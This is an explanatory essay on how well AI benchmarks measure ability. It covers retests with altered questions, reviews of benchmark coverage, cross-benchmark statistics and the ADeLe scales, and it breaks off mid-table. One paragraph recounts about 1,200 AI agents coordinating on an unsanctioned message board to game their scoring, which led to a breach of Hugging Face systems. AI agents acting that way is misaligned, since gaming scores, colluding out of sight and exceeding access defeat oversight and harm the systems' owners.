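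In March 2026, researchers repeated Apple's test of irrelevant clauses with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each of 1,000 questions and kept the 945 that were usable. At first they found much the same drop as in 2024. Then they used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each clause was really irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed mentions a bulk discount on an order too small to qualify. In one that failed, officials later counted three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which a careful reader might well take into account. On the 117 remaining questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

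A set of 117 questions is large enough to reveal a drop of 32 points, though it could miss a drop of a few points. The audit therefore removes most of the case that strong models can't ignore irrelevant facts. Its weakness is that a language model did the auditing. If models share a tendency to read too much into stray remarks, the auditor will call those remarks ambiguous and discard the questions that would expose the tendency. A second AI auditor passed 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the drop also vanished under its standard. This supports the result, but human judges would provide a better check.

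One result from the original experiment also counts against ambiguity as the full explanation. If a model is only unsure what the questioner wants, examples should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two models eight solved problems in which the right answer ignored the extra clause. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. These small 2024 models did have trouble with irrelevant facts, although judging by the audit, newer and larger models mostly have trouble with unclear questions.

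### Harder problems and newer models

Leading models now score so highly on school maths that a retest has little room to show a drop. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) instead made variants of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, dating from 1938 to 2024. Some variants only rename the symbols, for example by replacing *x* with a random string of letters and digits. Others change the constants and rebuild the problem so that the same chain of reasoning still solves it.

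The study tested 18 models, including o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its score fell by 4.7 percentage points when random strings replaced the symbols, and by 12.9 points, a quarter of its score, when the constants were changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.9 points and Grok 4 lost 14.6, but these two and o3 remained the top three models, in the same order.

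The Putnam is an old competition with published solutions, so contamination is a plausible explanation for the drops. It explains the renaming results less well, since o3 did slightly better than before when the new symbols were sensible descriptive phrases. Long random strings may just be harder to work with, for people too. The larger drops may also come from how Hao and colleagues made the variants. They had o3 write and check them and had AI systems grade the answers, with people checking a tenth of the material. Competition problems have carefully chosen constants, so a problem with new ones may be messier even when the same argument works.

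For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and edited each one twice. The original method still works after the simple edit but not after the hard one, which may change only a few words. Among the 18 models tested, o1-mini's score fell by 16.5 points on the hard edits and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by 12.9. Some of the drop is by design, because the edited problems are harder. But models also made the more revealing error of applying the original method where it no longer worked.

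*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model settings, including later models such as GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 4. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points on the GSM-Symbolic questions. Singh and colleagues then made their own variants of GSM8K by keeping the numbers and the answer but changing the story, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. Scores fell by an average of 2.3 points on the full set of 685 variants.

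They also report far larger drops, including an average relative fall of about 28%, but these come from a filtered set. The strictest filter removes every variant that three other models all solved, leaving only questions that at least one of them failed. Almost any other model will do worse on those questions, and the originals did not go through the same filter. Filtering raises the average drop on the GSM8K variants from 2.3 points to 12.0, and most of that increase probably reflects the selection of hard questions. The unfiltered figure better indicates how much these models depend on the original stories.

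In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) deliberately search for hard variants of questions. Their program starts from one version of a question, changes one blank at a time, and keeps the versions that push the model's internal activity furthest from its usual pattern on questions it gets right. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. On randomly drawn variants, accuracy fell by 9.7% for the smallest Llama model and 2.2% for the largest Qwen model, compared with 17.6% and 9.0% on the variants the search found. Llama-3.1-70B held up best, with a drop of 2.3% even under the search.

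Average accuracy on random variants is the useful measure for someone who wants to know how a model will do on next week's homework. But anyone who plans to let the model calculate drug doses unsupervised has good reason to care about the worst case, the rare combination of name and number that makes it fail, even if a benchmark of ordinary size would probably never contain it.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, keeping the mathematics the same but scrambling the text. Problems were written backwards, in zigzags across a grid, or with the words of two problems interleaved, and each prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did well. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, which lowers its score but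 doesn't show whether it could have solved them. Five open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. Few users will write a question in a zigzag, so these results are better evidence of how models process text than of how much their ordinary scores mislead.

Across these studies, the strongest models tend to lose little on tasks they do well and more on tasks they find hard. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested that pattern directly. They asked nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 ways, using paraphrases, stray characters, and different numbers of worked examples and randomness settings. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. A model's accuracy on a dataset accounted for 92.4%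 of the variation in its robustness. On film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. Accuracy and consistency were both much lower on graduate-level science.

Part of this link is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allowed for that by calculating how consistent a model would be if its errors fell at random, which gives 33% to 54% for the film reviews. Real models would exceed that figure in any case, because their errors cluster on the hard questions. Models with similar scores can also differ in consistency. On one reading test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. None of the 24 changes introduced new numbers or a new answer, so the study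 doesn't show whether models become equally consistent under the kind of change that GSM-Symbolic makes.

Even so, it suggests that a drop on varied questions often means the model has not mastered the task, which its score may have shown already. A large drop is mainly a concern when the model also has a high score. GPT-6 Astra's drop on the newer flaws in ExploitBench may be such a case.

### Why most benchmarks leave variations out

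Programs can produce millions of new questions, but most benchmarks still use a fixed list. The main obstacle is that each new question needs a correct answer. The question about Sophie's toys is easy to vary because someone can write its solution as a formula, but nobody can do that for a photograph, a legal opinion or a request to repair a program. A change to the facts of a legal case may change the right answer, and then a lawyer has to work it out again.

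Singh and colleagues avoid having to work out new answers by holding the answer fixed and changing everything else. A model that has memorised 14 as the answer to a problem will therefore still be right after the story changes. Variants with new answers guard against this, but they need a formula or an expert.

It is also hard to keep difficulty constant, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic show. And a program that fills in blanks can produce questions that make no sense. Singh and colleagues found a GSM-Symbolic question in which Andre catches six cod, but the text gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last. The question would have made sense with three fish, but with six it can't be answered, so a model marked wrong on it hasn't made a mistake. The 2025 checks did not catch this question. Singh and colleagues had people review every one of their own variants, and still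 rejected about 4% of those that had passed the automatic checks.

Benchmark makers also have reason to prefer a fixed list of questions because it makes models easier to compare over time. When Mirzadeh and colleagues scored Gemma2-9B on 50 sets of 100 variants, its best result was more than 12 points above its worst. If every developer drew a new set for each launch, luck could easily decide which model came first. Averaging over many sets removes most of this luck, but requires running the test many times. Benchmark makers could draw new questions each year and run both old and new models on them, but developers withdraw old models, so a chart that begins in 2024 would lose its early points.

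Variants also stop being new once somebody publishes them. When Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had got wrong, its accuracy on templates held out of the training rose from 69% to as much as 83%. The model may have got better at school maths or at the style of these templates. Either way, a developer could do the same before a launch. To prevent this over the long term, the organisers have to keep generating new questions and hold them in private, which takes more work than posting a file.

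These difficulties matter more for some tasks than for others. In arithmetic, logic puzzles and many programming exercises, a computer can easily check the answers to new questions, so the reasons for keeping a fixed list are mostly habit and convenience. For medicine or law, a new set of questions written by experts, modeled on GSM1k, is probably the better choice.

### What a drop proves

A model may score lower on new questions because it saw the old ones in training, but the old ones may also have been easier, clearer or closer to a familiar format. Golikov and colleagues point out that when a model fails after a question's numbers are changed, the score alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly or calculated badly. The Python version of the test made it possible to tell which was true for phi-2, but few variation studies include anything like it.

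Better designs can separate the explanations. GSM1k matched its new problems to the old ones for difficulty before comparing scores, so the drops it found are better evidence of memorisation than those in GSM-Symbolic. Another approach is to compare older benchmarks, which models have had more chance to memorise, with newer ones. Singh and colleagues found that scores fell by 5% on variants of a test from 2022, negligibly on variants of one from 2024, and not at all on variants of one from November 2025. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but three tests on different subjects are too few to be sure.

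The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that models sometimes gave the original answer to a faulty variant of a question. One variant is about mixing two fruit drinks. The original question says that the peach drink is four-sixths water, and its answer is 14 litres. The variant says 60% water, which makes the answer 13.4 litres. Correct reasoning from the variant's text alone would not give 14. But such cases are rare, and a model that has memorised some answers may still be able to work out others.

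A retest can also put a rough limit on how much memorisation adds to a score. If the variants are no easier than the originals, the score on the variants is a fair estimate of what the model can do without having seen the exact questions. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original school maths questions and 94.9% on the variants, so memorised answers can't have added much. On Putnam problems, memorisation could account for up to about 13 of o3's 51.5 points, though some of that gap may be due to the variants being harder.

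The absence of a drop doesn't prove that a model can reason. A "big switch" like the 2003 program for IQ tests could store 100 formulas, one for each GSM-Symbolic template. For Sophie's problem, it would store "total minus the sum of the other three". It would get full marks on all 5,000 variants but fail on a problem whose structure matched none of the templates. Generated variations can rule out memorised answers, but to rule out memorised methods, someone has to write problems that need a new method.

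## Reviews of what benchmarks contain

Retests can't show which tasks researchers never tested. To find those, someone has to read many benchmarks and record what each contains. Several teams have done this since 2024, and their reviews are the most direct evidence on whether benchmarks give a narrow picture. The reviews' reliability depends on which benchmarks the reviewers chose and whether two people reading the same paper would classify it the same way.

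### Definitions, samples and statistics

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A small language model screened those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the screening model wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

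The reviewers recorded what each benchmark is supposed to measure, what tasks it includes, how they are scored and what its makers conclude. In about 70% of cases, the makers wanted to measure a general ability, such as reasoning, rather than performance in one particular application. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, so we can see how often they agreed.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two reviewers |
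|---|---|---|
| The paper does not define what the benchmark measures | 22% | 54% |
| Experts dispute the definition | 48% of those with one | 49% |
| The makers used data that was easy to get (convenience sampling) | 27% or 39% | 38% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53% | 54% |
| The paper reports error margins or statistical tests | 16% | not given |
| The conclusions stay within the definition | 96% | 93% |

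Bean and colleagues give inconsistent figures for convenience sampling. In one passage, they say 12% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27% in part, which makes 39%, but later they give 27% as the total. They illustrate the problem with convenience sampling using AIME, a school mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses them may not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

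The reviewers agreed least on some of the findings that sound worst for benchmarks. In judging whether a paper gave a definition, they agreed on only 54% of papers. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66%. Evidently the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as a definition, and another group of experts might have found a quite different share of papers with one. Agreement on sampling methods was also low, though that figure is an average overlap because reviewers could tick several methods.

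Some flaws in benchmarks take less judgement to identify, such as missing error margins. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites a study by Reuel and colleagues of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, which found that no more than ten ran the test several times or reported statistical significance. Without these checks, readers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

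The last row of the table is the most favourable to benchmark makers and the most reliable. If their conclusions nearly always stay within their own definitions, much of the exaggeration probably comes later, when other people cite the score as evidence of something broader. However, a vague definition is easy to stay within. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they are less comfortable with interpreting its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

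### Work that depends on other people

Conference papers leave out the benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these in its sample of 522. The sample combines all 106 benchmarks listed in two public indices, 321 conference papers that won an award or a prominent place on the programme, and 166 benchmarks that at least two of five leading AI labs reported for their main models. Some appeared in more than one group.

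Most benchmarks give the model a clear goal, the information it needs and permission to act, so the only difficulty is technical. In an organisation, people often have to obtain those things from one another. After a merger, for example, someone in human resources may have to determine the official start dates of a group of employees. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Barres and colleagues looked at whether benchmarks omit this organisational difficulty, which they divide into six dimensions. The table illustrates each with an invented detail of the merger case.

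| Dimension | What it concerns | In the merger case | Benchmarks that include it (of 522) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | Payroll and human resources each need figures from the other | 19 |
| Information structure | Who holds the relevant knowledge, and whether sources agree | The handbook contradicts the merger agreement | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | Only the legal department can approve an exception | 27 |
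| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | Enrolment closes on Friday and the consultant is slow to reply | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether the people involved want the same outcome, and what they stand to gain or lose | A former employee would profit from an earlier date | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The two companies amend the agreement halfway through | 45 |

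The papers describe only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) as including any of the six conditions, and about half of those include just one. Benchmark makers know about these conditions, since 60% of the papers mention at least one, but only 16% report a separate result for any of them. Without such a result, a low score doesn't show whether the model got the calculation wrong or failed to ask the right person.

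Where the conditions do appear, they tend to take simple forms. Of the 27 benchmarks with an authority structure, 11 reduce it to a written policy that the model must follow. Only four of the 522 include knowledge that a colleague holds. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both based on real professional work, but neither includes any of the six dimensions, because the model works alone and gets all its materials at the start.

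The share of benchmarks that include an organisational dimension is rising, from one of the 49 published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published between January and October 2026. Part of the increase comes from the indices, whose recent versions favour tests of agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps).

Test designers have a good reason to leave colleagues out. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can calculate start dates, the score shouldn't depend on whether the consultant replied that day. Barres et al. accept that holding such conditions constant can be essential for measuring technical skill. When designers do include other people, they commonly have a language model play them, and nobody has settled how well the model stands in for a human.

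A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, also did the coding for this study. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation, and the researchers checked that each quotation appeared in the paper. When they ran the coding again on 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the answers. Agreement would be high even by chance, because about 92% of all the answers in the study were "no", and two runs that answered at random in those proportions would agree about 86% of the time. Comparing the two runs would also miss any mistake that the model makes consistently.

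Two of the four researchers, Barres and Barton, work at Mercor. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), explains in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company supplies AI labs and other businesses with evaluations and training data. Mercor therefore stands to gain if customers believe that existing benchmarks leave a lot out.

In the same study, Barres and colleagues also examined a second sample of 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, and 77% of them included at least one of the six dimensions. Only 48 of these also belonged to the prominent sample. Researchers have therefore built hundreds of tests with some organisational content, but the indices, award committees and AI labs rarely choose them. Many represent office work poorly, though. Of the 165 with interdependent tasks, 108 involve other agents or players in a game, and only seven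 involve colleagues.

### Which jobs the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts from jobs rather than benchmarks, using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks they involve. A lawyer's 22 tasks include drafting contracts, presenting evidence and supervising legal assistants. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match every item to the O\*NET tasks it resembles. A task counts as covered if at least five items match it.

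By this rule, 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Most tasks in those 208 are still uncovered, since they have 924 covered tasks in total, an average of between four and five each, while the average occupation has about 20 tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

Coverage is concentrated in office and professional work. Of the 208 occupations with at least one covered task, 193 are in twelve of O\*NET's 22 job families, including computing, law, management, science and teaching. Those 193 make up 36% of the occupations in the twelve families. In the other ten families, which include construction, farming, repair and transport, only 15 of 382 occupations (4%) have a covered task. There are gaps within office work too. The benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI is likely to affect, but hardly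 any of those that legal secretaries and court clerks do.

Mercor calls these results provisional, and most of its choices lower the coverage figures. Any list of 29 benchmarks omits others that would cover some of the missing tasks. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks from each job family and excluded saturated benchmarks and tests made up only of questions. Excluding saturated benchmarks makes the map hard to interpret, because a blank task may be one whose tests models have already mastered.

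O\*NET is also incomplete, which has the opposite effect. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database doesn't list, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). If those occupations have about 20 listed tasks each, which is the average, the interviews increased the number of tasks by more than half.

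The exact percentages therefore mean little. The contrast between desk work and manual work is too large for most of these choices to explain, though the decision to look for tests of AI agents probably accounts for part of it.

### What benchmarks seldom test

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed published criticism of benchmarks. They began with the paper by Raji and colleagues on "general" benchmarks, followed its references and the later works that cite it, and repeated this for each relevant paper they found. They collected about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine groups. Because they selected studies for being critical, their review shows which omissions researchers in different fields keep noticing, but not how common each fault is.

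Researchers often complain that benchmarks mostly test text, even though many models also handle images and sound. Safety tests are almost entirely in English. Researchers also object that evaluators judge everything a model can do from a single test run, and that it's hard to tell from a score when and why the model fails. In medicine, Blagec and colleagues compared the available benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. Most didn't meet those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently.

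Taken together, the reviews suggest a list of kinds of work that benchmarks seldom test. Newer benchmarks have begun to cover some of it:

- Long work with colleagues is rare. Only two of the 522 prominent benchmarks, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer, have tasks that depend on colleagues' work. TheAgentCompany places a model in a simulated software firm, where it may have to persuade a colleague to reduce an order that exceeds the budget. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated manager who posts purchasing limits and exceptions.
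- Some tests are long but solitary. In Vending-Bench 2 a model runs a vending business with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, but has no colleagues or boss. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in banking, law and consulting that take several hours, and the best model on that leaderboard scores 75.5%.
- Few tests require a model to question a user. In 16 of the 522, the model must get information from a simulated one. τ²-bench, a customer-service test that Barres helped to create, compares a model that performs every step itself with one that has to guide a customer through some of them. Having to guide the customer cut the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, both models from 2025.
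- Models rarely have to notice a problem that nobody assigned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The model correctly replied that either date would preserve her tax break, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027.
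- Physical work is largely missing from these reviews as well as from the benchmarks they cover. Bean and colleagues, for instance, kept only tests suited to models that handle text and images. Robots may therefore have better tests than the reviews suggest.
- Learning on the job gets little attention. Only two of the 522 benchmarks involve tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up from examples and practice because nobody can fully put it into words. ARC-AGI-3 does test learning during a game, but a new employee has to learn over months and remember the lessons.

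### Untested abilities and untested weaknesses

The reviewers read papers and didn't test any systems, so this list doesn't show what AI can't do. A model may be good at something long before anyone writes a benchmark for it. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified tasks from Mercor's new accounting benchmark to 12 junior accountants and to models released since 2024. OpenAI's o3, which came out in spring 2025, did better than the average accountant. At least on these well-defined tasks, AI had reached that level more than a year before there was a benchmark for it.

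Coordination between agents is a more alarming example. Only four of the 522 prominent benchmarks have tasks that depend on other agents or players in a game. Yet Barres and colleagues recount that in July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents organised themselves through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This behaviour was undesirable, but it required considerable ability to work together.

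AI can also have weaknesses in work that benchmarks don't test, as the drop on τ²-bench and the missed tax deadline suggest. Counting benchmarks doesn't show whether these hidden weaknesses are more common than hidden strengths. The reviews therefore support the criticism that benchmarks are narrow, but they don't show whether scores make AI look better or worse than it is.

Whether benchmarks are too narrow depends on how well scores in one field predict scores in another, which the reviews don't examine. If a model's results in law and accounting reliably predicted its results in insurance, the lack of an insurance benchmark would matter much less. A covered task may also be poorly measured. Five matching items are enough for Mercor to count a task as covered, but if a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

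## Statistical studies across many benchmarks

Researchers can use scores that developers have already published to test how well scores in one field predict scores in another. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, hide some of the scores, and check how closely the rest predict them.

### Predicting one score from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built such a table for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, as it stood in May 2026. Developers report different benchmarks for different models, so only 23% of the cells contain a score. A program called BenchPress estimates the rest. An invented table with four models and three tests shows the principle:

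| Model | Law | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) |
| B | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) |
| C | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 50% (0) |
| D | 95% (3) | 88% (2) | ? |

The numbers in brackets are rounded log-odds, the natural logarithm of the percentage right divided by the percentage wrong. D leads C by 7 percentage points in law and 15 in maths, but its lead in log-odds is 1 in both. If its lead is also 1 in programming, D's missing result has log-odds of 1, or 73% right.

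The same answer comes from giving each model a single number (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D) and each test a difficulty (0 for law, 1 for maths, 2 for programming). Every result in the table is then the model's number minus the test's difficulty. Statisticians call a number that accounts for results on many tests at once a common factor. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis of the index found a general capability plus a remainder that depended on the developer. Burnham called the remainder "claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

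Real models have strengths that a single number does not show. Suppose model E matches C in law and maths but gets 73% in programming, where C gets 50%. BenchPress gives each model two numbers in addition to its overall level, and each benchmark two corresponding weights. If models that do unexpectedly well in programming usually do so in software repair too, BenchPress raises its estimate of E's software-repair score. In trials with a related method, the error in predicting hidden scores was lowest with two factors and rose with more.

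When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress estimated them with a median error of 4.6 points. Their headline error was lower, at 3.93 points, using scores from only five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1, Codeforces (a rating from programming contests) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). But they chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

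A stricter test had BenchPress predict scores for 27 models, using only data from models released before each one. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten, but these medians again count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 scores in the table and ten of them known, ten of the 30 errors would be zero, and the median would be near the fifth-smallest of the 20 real errors.

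With an error of four or five points, the completed table shows roughly where a model stands, but it is less useful for deciding which model leads. It ordered two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs. Errors are smaller on benchmarks where scores bunch together, but the gaps between the leading models are smaller there too.

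In a side experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on a benchmark after removing every other benchmark in the same category, such as all the other maths tests when predicting a maths test. The error did not change detectably, so scores in other subjects evidently carried most of the information. This result bears more on the charge that benchmarks are narrow than the headline figure does, and it favours the defenders of benchmarks.

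The evidence has gaps, though. BenchPress's predictions can only be checked against published scores. If a developer ran a benchmark and kept a poor result private, BenchPress's estimate could be far too high and nobody outside would know. Its table also has no tests of speech or robotics. The reported finding that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models is based on small tables, because few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks. One of these tables has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors would explain any table of that size perfectly.

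### Why scores rise together

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together across language models even if the benchmarks don't measure a single ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Several factors could similarly link benchmark scores. Newer models are usually larger and have trained on more data, and their developers have worked on law, maths and programming all at once. Companies also tend to release only the models that did well in their own tests.

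*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, examines how much of the correlation between benchmark scores is related to model size. It uses 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that a model's size predicts. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and size accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor.

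Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best explained as a stand-in for size. The results don't fully support this, since most of the correlation remained after the adjustment. Kearns's factor models also weaken the argument. The preferred model, which includes size, replaces the dominant factor with three factors that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, but a version without size gives almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. In both models, Kearns first converted the scores to log-odds. It seems the conversion broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

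An ability can be real even if it is linked to a model's size, just as pulling power is a property of a lorry even though it depends on the size of the engine. It is harder to tell whether the correlations will last. Kearns predicted results on each of 19 tasks from the other 18 and did better than an existing method on 12 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models, but its size is uncertain. Kearns gives its share of the variation as 65.6%, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85%.

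These correlations describe the general-purpose models that companies have chosen to build, and they hold as long as companies keep building them in much the same way. BenchPress predicted new models less accurately when it had learned only from the oldest third of the table, and its error varied about fortyfold between models. Models with no close relative in the table were among the harder ones to predict. If a developer trained a system only on mathematics, its maths score would stop predicting its results in law.

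### Tests of reasoning, knowledge and bias

To judge a test's construct validity, social scientists check whether its results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and less strongly with those of tests of different things (discriminant validity). Two thermometers in the same room, for example, should agree, and their readings should correlate more closely with each other than with a barometer's.

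*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks. The researchers ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Seventeen were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety, including bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. The researchers dropped four saturated benchmarks and four where answer formatting had distorted the rankings, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

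The capability benchmarks ranked the models similarly, even when they were meant to test different abilities. Rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those from other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues also checked this on individual answers. For every pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict held-out answers using either one number per model for both benchmarks or a separate number for each. Separate numbers improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, two reasoning tests differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test.

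Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two tests of bias, or two tests of refusal, often ranked the models in unrelated orders, and sometimes in opposite ones. A good result on one bias test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. The tests may still be well built, since "bias" may cover several traits that aren't correlated. The method can detect real distinctions between tests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and using separate numbers for these two kinds of test improved the predictions by 0.062, the most of any pairing.

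The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers formed a separate group. A benchmark's gender-bias results were also closer to its own racial-bias results than to another benchmark's gender-bias results.

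BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reading carefully.

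These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The failure to separate reasoning from knowledge may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. A very large model beats a very small one at nearly everything, including tests of both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general advantage before comparing the tests, and they suggest that later work should. Among models of similar strength, reasoning and knowledge scores might well diverge.

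The study implies that ten capability scores in a launch announcement may contain little more information than two or three, so an eleventh would probably add little. But capability scores can't replace a safety test, and neither can a different safety test.

### ADeLe, a common scale for items and models

Correlations can show that models that do well on one test tend to do well on another, without showing why. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of each test item and then rates each model on the same scales. One of the researchers, Hernández-Orallo, had long argued for measuring abilities instead of skill at tasks.

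Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it, which can make it harder without calling for a particular ability. Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

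The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for reasoning with quantities.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, following written descriptions with three sample items for each level. Five people independently rated a sample and then agreed on a common answer. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

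To find a model's ability on one scale, say knowledge of natural science, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on all the items.
2. They keep the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science.
3. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
4. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

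Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on this scale and answered 62% of the items in that plot correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its score below 40%, but would not change the curve or the 4.3. An ordinary score depends on the mix of items, as it did for the letter sorter. This measure is meant to remove that dependence, but it does so only partly, because the items in the plot often make other demands that are just as high.

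A comparison between a model and an item then works like this. The preprint imagines a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Suppose the four scales are verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, science knowledge and understanding other minds:

| | Comprehension | Logic | Science | Other minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
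| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

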